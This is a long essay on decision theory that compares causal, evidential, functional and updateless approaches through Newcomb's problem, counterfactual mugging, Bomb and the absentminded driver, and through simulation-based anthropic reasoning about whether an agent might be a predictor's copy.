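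Decision theorists have long disputed whether one-boxers or two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, observe that one-boxers usually leave richer, while two-boxers do better among people who face the same box contents. They argue that any sensible decision theory will come out best by its own standard. The strongest objection to a theory is therefore a case that makes its standard look foolish.

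They offer such a case against EDT. A prisoner's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he will choose the same way each time. If he pays, the red light he sees may be the result of an earlier payment, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. An EDT agent pays for this reassurance, although the captors torture payers as often as non-payers.

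Paying doesn't leave the prisoners better off on any comparison. In MacAskill's Bomb case, by contrast, out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, all but about one save $100. Bomb shows how much the updateless standard can require of the one unlucky agent, but it doesn't make the standard look foolish in quite the way the prisoners' case does.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

Critics of FDT can still agree that some agents should become the sort of person who pays. In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Philosophers call this rational irrationality. MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading because it suggests that a single act is both rational and irrational, when the disposition is rational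 and the act isn't.

MacAskill proposes global CDT, in which an agent judges acts, dispositions, rules and anything else she likes by their causal expected utility. She can say that paying the driver is the wrong act but that it is good to be someone who pays, because drivers give rides to such people. MacAskill suspects that supporters of FDT have confused a standard for judging acts with a procedure for making decisions. The rules of chess define winning as checkmate, but a player who thought only about that definition would play badly. She does better to follow advice about openings and the value of pieces, which doesn't change what counts as winning.

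Global CDT works well for the hitchhiker while she is still in the desert. Schmied argues that it fails in counterfactual mugging if the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. By then, a disposition to pay has no better effects than the act of paying. The agent could call the disposition good by using the probabilities she had before the toss, but then she is already judging it updatelessly, and a critic would have to explain why she may judge dispositions this way but not acts.

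Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward consequences for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a one-boxer has a friend who can see into box B. Whatever is in it, the friend would tell her that she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If she looks for herself, she becomes certain of the contents, and Guaranteed Payoffs then requires her to take both, so she can take one box and respect the principle only as long as she doesn't look.

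In an example from Isaacs and Levinstein, experimenters will show an EDT agent the contents of box B unless she pays them $1. She knows that she will take both boxes if she sees inside, and that the predictor has foreseen this, so she expects to see an empty box and leave with $1,000. If she pays, she will take only box B and probably get $1 million. She would therefore pay up to about $999,000 to avoid looking. A UDT agent doesn't mind looking, because she will take only box B whatever she sees. A CDT agent doesn't mind either, because she will take both boxes in any case. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore fits best with taking both boxes whether or not the agent has looked inside.

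### Acting as though she had committed

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who never made a commitment can act as though she had. Suppose the predictor never errs. If she takes only box B, she finds a million dollars there, because the predictor foresaw that she would. Her choice shows that she was already the kind of agent who takes one box, and she gets everything a formal commitment would have brought her.

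After tails, the same advice gives her nothing.

| What she does | What she finds out about herself | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box in Newcomb's problem | She was already someone who would take one box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | She was not | $1,000 |
| Pays Omega after tails | She was already someone who would pay | −$100 |
| Refuses after tails | She was not | $0 |

If she pays, she learns that Omega would have given her $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but she won't receive that money. She would rather learn that she had never been committed to paying, and she can learn that by refusing.

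In one variant of the coin game, Omega asks an agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who would pay either way gets $9,900 for certain, while one who would refuse either way gets nothing. If she considers only the outcome she sees, and treats her response to the other outcome as fixed, she refuses and misses out on money she could actually have had.

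This is a good reason not to ignore what one would have done in other circumstances, but a weaker reason to pay in Nesov's game, where she would be paying for the benefit of a self who doesn't exist. In the variant, she can pay purely for her own benefit, because she reasons the same way whichever side comes up, so if she pays now, she would also have paid on the other side.

### What else could persuade her?

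An agent might make a meta-commitment, such as Schmied's great commitment. Anyone who has heard of counterfactual mugging but not yet faced it still has time to do so. But a CDT or EDT agent who first considers the commitment after the coin lands tails would exclude this game from it, because including the game would cost her $100 and future predictors would treat her just as well if she didn't.

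She might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin fell heads. If she gives a dollar there more than 1% of the weight of a dollar here, she should pay, because $10,000 × 1% is $100. In Bomb, if she values her life at $10 million, she should take Left if she gives the worlds where the predictor was right a weight above about 10⁻¹⁹. But she may give them no weight at all. Schmied points out that nothing in Bomb suggests that these other versions of her exist. Someone who believes that every possible outcome really happens somewhere has a reason to care, but Nesov stipulated that the coin fell tails in practically every branch of the universe. If Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin, the other outcome would be impossible. Caring about such worlds explains why some people would pay, but it doesn't show that people who don't care about them are making a mistake.

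She might also suspect that she is Omega's simulation of the real agent. That would give her a reason to pay even if she didn't care about worlds that don't exist. But she would have to doubt that the coin really fell tails, and Nesov described Omega as completely honest. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the predictor need not have run a simulation at all.

Finally, she might reach UDT by rejecting everything else. She might reject CDT because its followers take both boxes, and EDT because its followers give up smoking when smoking does no harm. TDT avoids both results, but its followers update, so they need a view about how likely they are to be each of several indistinguishable copies. Some of these views lead people to accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. UDT avoids the question but raises others, such as how to choose a prior and whether to set aside mathematics she already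 knows. And she can hardly reject TDT because its followers refuse to pay Omega unless she already thinks that refusing is a mistake.

These reasons recommend different behaviour:

| Her reason | Does she pay after tails? | Does she take Left in Bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-commitment | Only if she made it early enough | Only if she made it early enough |
| Concern for other possible worlds | If their weight is above 1% | Even if their weight is tiny |
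| Doubt about where she is | If she may be in Omega's forecast | If she may be in a forecast and cares what happens to the real agent |
| Rejection of the alternatives | Yes, if her prior still allows for heads | Yes, if her prior still allows for an empty box |

### Making a bad outcome impossible

Soares has a different reply to people who think that the agent should consider only the situation in front of her. His example, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a case known as XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do on receiving a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

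- she has no termites and would pay
- she has termites and would not pay

Suppose that the predictor is never wrong. Her response to the letter then determines when she receives one.

| | If she has termites | If she has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for a policy of refusing. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays anyway, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying can't get rid of termites.

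Soares adds that refusing makes one of the possibilities inconsistent. Before deciding whether to send the letter to someone with a sound house, the predictor has to work out what she would do. If she would refuse, the letter's claim would be false, so he doesn't send it. Soares thinks that all decisions work like this. An agent who follows a fixed procedure will choose only one of her options, so the others she considers won't happen. She chooses well if the bad outcomes are among those that won't happen.

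CDT agents do this too. In another of Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100, and someone tells her that she will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has hit her brain, which would mean a hospital bill of $1,000. An EDT agent believes this and takes the $1. A CDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the claim was false.

The argument has some force in Bomb. If the agent would take Left on seeing a bomb there, the predictor will almost certainly predict this and leave Left empty. With a perfect predictor, nobody could see a bomb in Left and still take it. MacAskill's predictor has a tiny chance of error, so this can happen, and his agent is in that situation. Her policy of taking Left made it very unlikely that she would see a bomb, but following the policy now can't prevent what has already happened.

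The argument is weaker after the coin falls tails, because Omega then asks for the $100 whether or not it expects her to pay. No response of hers could have prevented the request. Whether she would pay affects only what she receives on heads. Someone could therefore accept Soares's argument about letters and bombs and still refuse to pay Omega.

Schwarz would say that a person holding a letter can't choose whether the blackmailer sent it. In *Notes on Can You Control the Past* (Soares, 2022), Soares partly agrees. He doesn't think that he controls the past as a whole person, with all his memories and passing thoughts. But he can reduce a choice to a simple problem, and a predictor may have worked out long ago how his decision procedure would answer it. He imagines a predictor who couldn't guess what he will doodle on a whiteboard but could easily guess whether he will take one box. He thinks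 his procedure controls that forecast. MacAskill's agent might reply that she will burn, not her procedure.

The forecast may not depend on her procedure at all. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, compares the agent and the predictor to a person and a calculator that both work out 34 + 42. MacAskill objects that many forecasts don't work like this. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance just by knowing where someone comes from. An FDT agent would probably then take both boxes, since her reasoning doesn't affect her nationality. If the predictor in Bomb had relied on nationality, a policy of taking Left wouldn't have kept the box empty, and the agent would have had no reason to adopt it.

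### How did she get there?

Demski, replying to MacAskill, thinks that whoever states a decision problem should also be able to say how agents come to face it. He calls this the construction and judges agents by how well they deal with all of it, so he objects to describing Bomb only from the moment when the agent sees the bomb. The construction of Bomb includes a predictor who almost never plants a bomb for someone who would take Left. If MacAskill had said only that Left would kill the agent and Right would cost $100, CDT and EDT agents would have seen no difference, but an FDT agent would have faced a different problem and taken Right.

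Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The gambler may be sorry, but the bet was still a good one. However, the gambler can't recover his stake. The agent is more like someone who lost a bet made on credit and knows that nobody will collect the debt, because she can still save her life for $100.

A more exact version of Demski's objection distinguishes a decision point from a decision problem. A decision point consists of an agent's current beliefs and values and the actions open to her. A decision problem is a process that takes any decision procedure as input and produces a history of the world, consulting the agent at one or more points. Critics of FDT usually judge an agent's choice at a decision point, while its supporters usually judge how well she does in the whole decision problem.

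The process also has to give her accurate beliefs, or it would be unfair to blame her for a bad result. In the smoking lesion case, she believes that smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But if everyone were a CDT agent who enjoyed smoking, everyone would smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking would not be evidence of it. It is therefore hard to put a CDT agent into the problem without telling her something false about people like her.

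Accuracy could mean either of two things when a predictor consults the agent about events that may never happen.

Observation calibration requires her beliefs to match the prior probabilities given what she observes. Omega may show her a coin that has fallen tails only to predict her response, and she may be certain that it really fell tails. The policy with the best average result over the whole process is then the one UDT recommends, so she should pay Omega and take Left.

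Subjective-state calibration requires her beliefs to be true as often as she expects, across every occasion when the process puts her in that state of mind, including those within forecasts. Suppose Omega consults a simulated version of her whenever the coin falls heads. Half the requests she hears will then be part of a forecast, so she can't be certain that the coin fell tails. If she wants the real agent to have the money, she can update on everything she knows and still have a reason to pay. Calibration of this kind suits CDT and EDT better because it gives an updateful agent the information she needs to choose well.

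In Bomb, the difference is enormous. If the predictor always shows a simulated agent a bomb, someone who would take Left sees one simulated bomb in every forecast, but a real bomb only once in a trillion trillion games. If these occasions count equally, she should be almost certain that the bomb in front of her isn't real. MacAskill's agent is certain that it is real, so her beliefs meet the first condition but not the second.

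Observation calibration allows for more kinds of predictor, including those who imagine the agent in situations that never arise. It also removes the need to decide how to count real and simulated occasions. But the best policy for a UDT agent depends on the prior, which the process doesn't provide. An EDT agent can decide without that prior, using only her present beliefs. A CDT agent can too, if she also has an account of what causes what.

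A critic can also reject the whole approach. Someone designing an agent has good reason to ask how it would do across an entire process, but a person standing in front of a bomb wants advice about that bomb, however she came to be there. David Lewis thought that decision theory should be able to advise people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. An adviser who dismissed their beliefs as badly calibrated would be no use to them.

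### Where the disagreement is only about words

In the hitchhiker's case, both sides want her to become someone who pays. They differ mainly over whether to call her payment in town irrational, as MacAskill would, or rational, as Yudkowsky and Soares would. If she pays either way, the word makes no difference to her or to the driver.

When the agent has made no commitment, the two sides disagree about more than words. After tails, someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her $100, while a UDT agent hands it over. The two sides also disagree about whether outcomes an agent has ruled out should count in her decision at all. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT with a case in which they consider one act optimal even though another would have better effects whatever the facts outside the agent's control. MacAskill and Schwarz would deny that any such act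 could be optimal.

An agent can refuse to pay Omega without contradicting her beliefs or desires if she cares only about the actual world, is sure she isn't a simulation Omega is running to predict her, and never committed to paying. The arguments for paying would have convinced her before the toss, and they may convince her to handle the next coin toss differently. But they give her a reason to pay this time only if she already accepts that a good policy is worth following after the chance to benefit has gone.

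The same disagreement can arise with much more at stake. Suppose a government tries to deter invasion by threatening to destroy the world, and the enemy invades anyway because it wrongly predicts that the government won't carry out the threat. The policy may have been the best one available, and everyone may have agreed to it, but carrying it out now would kill everyone without preventing anything.

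## Could I be the predictor's simulation of me?

An agent who refuses to pay Omega has to be sure that she isn't part of Omega's forecast. If a predictor makes its forecast by simulating her, she may be the simulation, and her choice may still affect the forecast. CDT can then give her a reason to take one box or to pay.

### A causal reason to take one box

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this idea to Newcomb's problem. According to *Outside the Box*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute, the computer scientist Radford Neal and the physicist David Deutsch independently proposed much the same solution.

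Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B for the real agent. If she is the real agent, the contents are already settled, and taking one box costs her $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that a CDT agent with these beliefs prefers one box by

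0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Taking only one box is better even if she thinks she is much less likely than that to be the simulation, as long as she puts the chance above 1 in 1,001.

The date of the forecast then matters less. The CDT agent who could commit on Tuesday still took both boxes when the predictor had scanned her on Monday. But if the predictor used that scan to simulate the choice she would make on Friday, then when Friday seems to arrive, she may be in the simulation, so she takes one box without having committed to anything.

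### Halfers and thirders

What she should believe is less obvious if the predictor only sometimes simulates her. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills box B or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. Box B is therefore full with probability 3/4 if she is a one-boxer and 1/4 if she is a two-boxer.

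Her position resembles Sleeping Beauty's in a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew that she would wake either way and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

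The agent in front of the boxes can reason in either way:

| Who she might be | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| The real agent, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The real agent, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With $1,000 in box A, a CDT agent takes one box on either view. If box A holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is still the better policy when judged beforehand, because it is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A CDT agent who is a thirder also takes one box, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000, but a halfer takes both, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

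Thirding gives the right answer here because it weights real and simulated choices by how often each occurs. Each game has one real choice and an average of 0.5 simulated choices, so a policy of one-boxing gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 and gives up 1 × $400,000. The thirder compares the same two amounts, each divided by the 1.5 choices in an average game.

Halfing works better with EDT. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence of what every copy of her does, so she already counts the effect of the simulated choice when she thinks about her own. If she is also a thirder, she gives that effect too much weight.

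| How she decides | Takes one box if box A holds less than |
|---|---|
| By the best policy beforehand | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $333,333 |
| EDT with halfing | $500,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |

A halfer CDT agent also has to know why the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose it always simulates her, but a quarter of the time it acts as if the simulation had made the other choice. It is as accurate as before, but every game now includes one real agent and one simulation, so halfers and thirders both assign probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box raises the chance of the million by 50 percentage points, which is worth $500,000. Both halfer and thirder CDT agents therefore take one box if box A holds less than $500,000. The thirder makes the same choice with either predictor, but the halfer's choice changes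 if box A holds between $333,333 and $500,000.

### The absentminded driver

The agreement between CDT with thirding and the best policy follows from a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* while studying people who forget. Their best-known example has no predictor.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit he reaches a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. The second exit leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he will have forgotten whether he has already passed another. If he continues with probability p each time, his plan is worth

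4p(1 − p) + p²

which is highest when p is 2/3, at about 1.33. Always continuing is worth 1.

When he reaches an exit, he has to estimate which one it is. Piccione and Rubinstein's rule, which later writers call generalised thirding, is

P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)]

where E[#(s)] is the expected number of times he will be in situation s, and the sum runs over all the situations he can't tell apart from it. On his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5.

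As a CDT agent, the driver assumes that what he does now won't change what he does at the other exit. Leaving the highway is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues past the first exit, the rest of his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if he continues past the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. A halfer would give the first exit a probability of 2/3 and value leaving at 1.33 and continuing at 1.67, so he would abandon the plan. So would a thirder who thought his choice determined what he does at both exits. The only plan that thirder wouldn't revise is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19.

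Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test for a CDT agent who uses generalised thirding. The proof works by imagining a policy that fails:

1. In some situation, the agent would do better by switching to another action this once.
2. She changes her policy so that she takes the better action slightly more often whenever she seems to be in that situation.
3. For a small enough change, she will hardly ever depart from the old policy twice in one game, so she can ignore the combined effect of several departures.
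4. The policy's value beforehand therefore rises by the size of the change, multiplied by her expected gain from switching once and by the expected number of times she faces the choice.
5. All three are positive, so the old policy wasn't the best one.

Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) applied the result to updateless agents. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for generalised thirding. The result covers Newcomb's problem, with opaque or transparent boxes, and counterfactual mugging, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega simulates the agent only when the coin falls heads, half the requests she hears occur in a simulation. For a CDT agent who cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the toss.

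### Bad policies can pass too

The converse of Piccione and Rubinstein's result is false, since a policy can pass the test without being the best one. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent who expects to press red on the other turn would lose $5 by switching to green now. Always pressing red therefore passes the test, although always pressing green pays twice as much. Taylor compares such policies to the bad equilibria of a cooperative game, where no player can improve the outcome alone.

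*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter test, which pairs EDT with a generalised form of halfing. Every ex ante optimal policy passes it, and every policy that passes it also passes the CDT test. An EDT agent who doesn't know which turn it is considers switching on both turns at once, so always pressing red fails the stricter test. If she does know, this version of EDT treats her choice on the other turn as fixed, and always pressing red passes.

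A policy that merely passes the CDT test is probably easier to find than the ex ante optimal policy, because the agent can start with any policy and keep making small improvements. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

### Can every predictor be treated as a simulator?

These results assume that any link between the agent and a predictor runs through exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can treat other links in the same way. Their model works as follows:

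1. The agent chooses a policy, which may involve randomising.
2. The policy determines how each of her "dependants" behaves. A dependant is any part of the world whose behaviour she takes to depend on hers, such as a predictor, a twin or her own later self.
3. The world starts in some state. Each state belongs to one dependant, whose action moves the world to another state.
4. This continues until the world reaches a final state, which determines the agent's payoff.

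Each dependant has a dependence function F, which gives its probability F(p) of cooperating when the agent cooperates with probability p. For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box and F(p) is the predictor's probability of filling the box. Cooper and colleagues judge policies beforehand, as an EDT agent would, so a forecast made before the agent was born counts as much as any other.

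If she can describe a dependant as something that runs simulations of her and reacts to what they do, Piccione and Rubinstein's result applies to it. Cooper and colleagues give three ways to construct such a description:

| Kind of simulation model | What it reproduces | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The whole dependence function | F is a polynomial in the probabilities of her actions, with no negative coefficients |
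| Approximate | The dependence function, ever more closely as the number of simulations grows | F is continuous, so it has no jumps |
| Local | Only the effect of small changes to the policy she expects to follow | F is differentiable, so it has a definite slope everywhere |

Some quite simple links between an agent and a dependant can't be modelled exactly by having the dependant simulate the agent. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and the dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p). If the agent always defects, the dependant never cooperates, so it must defect whenever all its simulations of the agent defect. If the agent cooperates half the time, all the simulations will occasionally defect by chance, and the dependant will then defect too. But the formula requires the dependant to cooperate every time when p = 1/2.

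Cooper and colleagues show that there are always policies that pass the test in each approximate model and approach the best policy as the models improve. But using approximate models also has a weakness, because a sufficiently odd series of them can make almost any other policy appear justified in the same way.

### Dorothea and Theodora

The main example in the paper is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. The police wake Theodora twice, with a drug that stops her from remembering the first time, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea's payoffs are:

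| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This can be modelled exactly as a simulation, although it looks nothing like one. On each waking, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 do what the majority do, and otherwise do the opposite. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, plus the real one. Generalised thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 in being the real Dorothea and 6/7 in being one of Theodora's simulations.

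If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. That is worth 3 to Dorothea, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has probability F(p). Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore

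6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

A policy that mixes the two actions passes the test if this value is zero, because she must be willing to take either action. Always defecting passes if the value is negative when p is 0, and always cooperating passes if it is positive when p is 1.

| How often Dorothea cooperates | Value of the policy beforehand | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 | Yes |
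| 36% of the time | 1.68 | Yes |
| 88% of the time | 2.19 | Yes |
| Always | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, cooperating 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating 36% of the time, both pass the test. The test therefore shows that Dorothea could follow the best policy as a CDT agent, but she can't use it to identify which policy is best.

### Generalised generalised thirding

In another version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so if she plans to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both wakings with that same probability, so she cooperates on each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). The best policy is to always try to cooperate, which is worth 2.9. The square root isn't a polynomial in p, so no exact simulation model exists, but a local one does.

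Cooper and colleagues also offer a method that needs no simulations at all, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It weights each situation s by a number ρ for the dependant who acts in it:

P(s) = ρ · E[#(s)] / Σ ρ′ · E[#(s′)]

Roughly, ρ measures how fast the dependant's policy changes as the agent's policy changes. The transformation function specifies what the dependant would do if the agent took a given action while "being" that dependant. If a simulation model exists, using its number of simulations as ρ gives exactly the same beliefs. The main theorem is that, if the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy passes if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise its ex ante value. Every ex ante optimal policy therefore passes.

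Dorothea can hold different credences in being herself, rather than a simulation, and still make the same choice. In the version with the drug, a local model with one simulation per decision gives her a credence of 1/3, while the weights that Cooper and colleagues choose for generalised generalised thirding give 1/6. She cooperates either way, because the transformation functions compensate for the difference. In the original version, she could suppose that Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores it, which would lower her credence from 1/7 to 1/9 without changing her choice.

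This makes it hard to regard the numbers as ordinary beliefs. If Theodora were running three simulations, 1/7 would be a thirder's answer to a question about how many Dorotheas there are. If she is only a twin who thinks similarly, nothing about her makes 1/7 more accurate than 1/9. The mathematics shows that a CDT agent can act on the best policy if she adopts suitable credences, but not that she has any evidence for them.

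### Jumps and shared coins

The method fails for some dependants whose behaviour changes abruptly as the agent's policy changes. A predictor might fill a box for someone who is certain to take one box but leave it empty for someone who is only 99.9% certain to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous dependence function, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief lets a CDT agent follow the best policy. They count a theory as reasonable if it meets two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, she must give some credence to being that copy and believe that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take it. Second, she must give no credence to being in situations that can't occur under her policy.

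The method also assumes that the agent and her copies randomise independently. Suppose she can either pay $1 to take one of two boxes or decline. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declined. If she and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, she finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. This is the best policy, and CDT with thirding allows it.

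If the real agent and the simulation see the same coin toss, they always choose the same box, so the real agent always finds it empty. Declining is now best. But if she expects to decline, the $3 is in a random box, and if she is the real agent, she would gain 50 cents on average by taking one. If she is the simulation, she is indifferent between her options, since the real agent will decline anyway. So if she gives any credence to being real, she prefers to take a box.

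### Does a predictor have to simulate?

Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor must be simulating the agent, because she could base her choice on any detail of her life. She might count the letters in a few words she remembers from summer camp and take one box if the total is odd. A predictor would have to know enough to foresee everything else about her to foresee this. Aaronson counted anything that can predict an agent this well as another copy of her.

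Aaronson's readers objected that a predictor needs to get only one choice right, and that most people don't decide by counting letters. One pointed out that if his solution became famous, a predictor could check whether the person had heard of it and accepted it. A driver who notices a blush, or a predictor who goes by nationality, needs even less information. Physics may also allow an accurate forecast without a simulation. Counterfactual quantum computation concerns learning what a computer would output without running it, and FQXi reports that work on it by a researcher named Hayden may undermine the case for taking one box.

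Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, if behavior alone determines what counts as her. The hitchhiker would then give some credence to being a hunch in the driver's mind. That is hard to accept, because she can see the town and feel the money in her pocket, and a hunch presumably can't see or feel anything.

This suggestion also removes a safeguard. A smoker who took smoking as evidence of the lesion could count the lesion as a dependant, and by the same mathematics she should then give some credence to being a lesion and stop smoking. The simulation story rules this out because lesions don't run copies of people. Without that story, she needs another reason to treat forecasts and lesions differently.

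Even real copies are a problem for this argument if they can tell themselves apart. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin's choice is still good evidence of the other's, but a twin who looks down knows which one she is. A CDT agent in red shoes would cooperate only if she gave some credence to being the twin in blue shoes, even though she can see that her own are red.

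### Can an honest Omega simulate her?

In counterfactual mugging, Omega needs a forecast only if the coin falls heads. If it makes the forecast by simulating the agent, it has to tell the simulated agent that the coin fell tails, which is false. This seems to conflict with the assumption that Omega is completely honest.

One reply is that Omega makes a claim only when it speaks to the real agent, much as a novelist doesn't lie by writing a character's lines. But then an agent who hears the words can't tell whether Omega is making a claim to her, so she no longer knows that the coin fell tails, as she does in Nesov's problem. Adding "and you are not a simulation" wouldn't help, because an accurate simulation would include those words too.

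If Omega won't let even a simulated agent hear anything false, it has to predict her choice without simulating her. The agent can then believe what she hears and knows she isn't a simulation, so under CDT she should keep her $100. Transparent boxes raise the same difficulty, since a simulated agent may see a million dollars in a box that the predictor hasn't yet filled.

### Whose money is it?

The calculation of $499,500 assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. In the discussion of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person would find in the box. Aaronson replied that it didn't matter. He had assumed that someone who suspects she is a simulation changes her beliefs but still aims to maximize the real person's earnings. The simulation might even vanish as soon as she had chosen.

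Aaronson noticed that this conflicts with another of Elga's puzzles. Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will punish the duplicate unless he surrenders. He can't be sure he isn't the duplicate, so he has a reason to surrender. The threat works only if the duplicate cares about what happens to himself. If he cared only about the original, as Aaronson's simulated chooser cares only about the real chooser, he would have no reason to surrender.

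Aaronson suggested that the cases may differ because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what a simulated person would want. Her reward might match the real person's or be the opposite of it, so it seems reasonable to focus on the real person's payoff, the only one specified. An agent could still be strictly selfish, caring only about what happens to her from now on. If she expects to keep the contents of whichever boxes she opens, simulated or not, she takes both. A little concern for the real agent can change this. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, she should take one box provided that, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real agent more than a fifth of a cent for herself.

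### Choosing without the belief

A UDT agent doesn't need to settle any of this. She asks how likely the predictor is to fill the box, or the driver to stop, given each policy she might have. She doesn't care whether the forecast came from a simulation, a brain scan or a look at her face, as long as it depends on her policy to the same degree. She can also accept that she is real and that the coin fell tails. The table assumes that the CDT agent is a thirder who cares about the real agent's payoff, and who thinks she might be a simulation only when the predictor runs simulations.

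| Case | CDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, by simulation | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, by a brain scan without simulation | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, by reading her face | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, by simulation | Pays, if she doubts that the coin fell tails | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, without simulation | Refuses | Pays |

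Simulation reasoning has an advantage for anyone convinced by MacAskill's objections to FDT, because the agent never knowingly chooses a worse outcome for the sake of a possibility she has ruled out. She takes one box because, for all she knows, doing so will cause the predictor to fill it. She doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because she isn't certain of her situation.

A causal decision theorist may therefore see no need to go further. On this view, an agent should take one box when her choice may cause the million to appear, and both boxes when the predictor has only made a good guess from her accent.

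## Can an agent work out its own choice by simulating itself?

A predictor with a copy of an agent's decision procedure can find out what she will do by running it. The agent has the procedure too, so she might hope to run it first and see what she chooses. Suppose she is a program with these instructions:

1. Run this program on the situation in front of you.
2. Look at what it chose and what came of the choice.
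3. Choose in the light of that.

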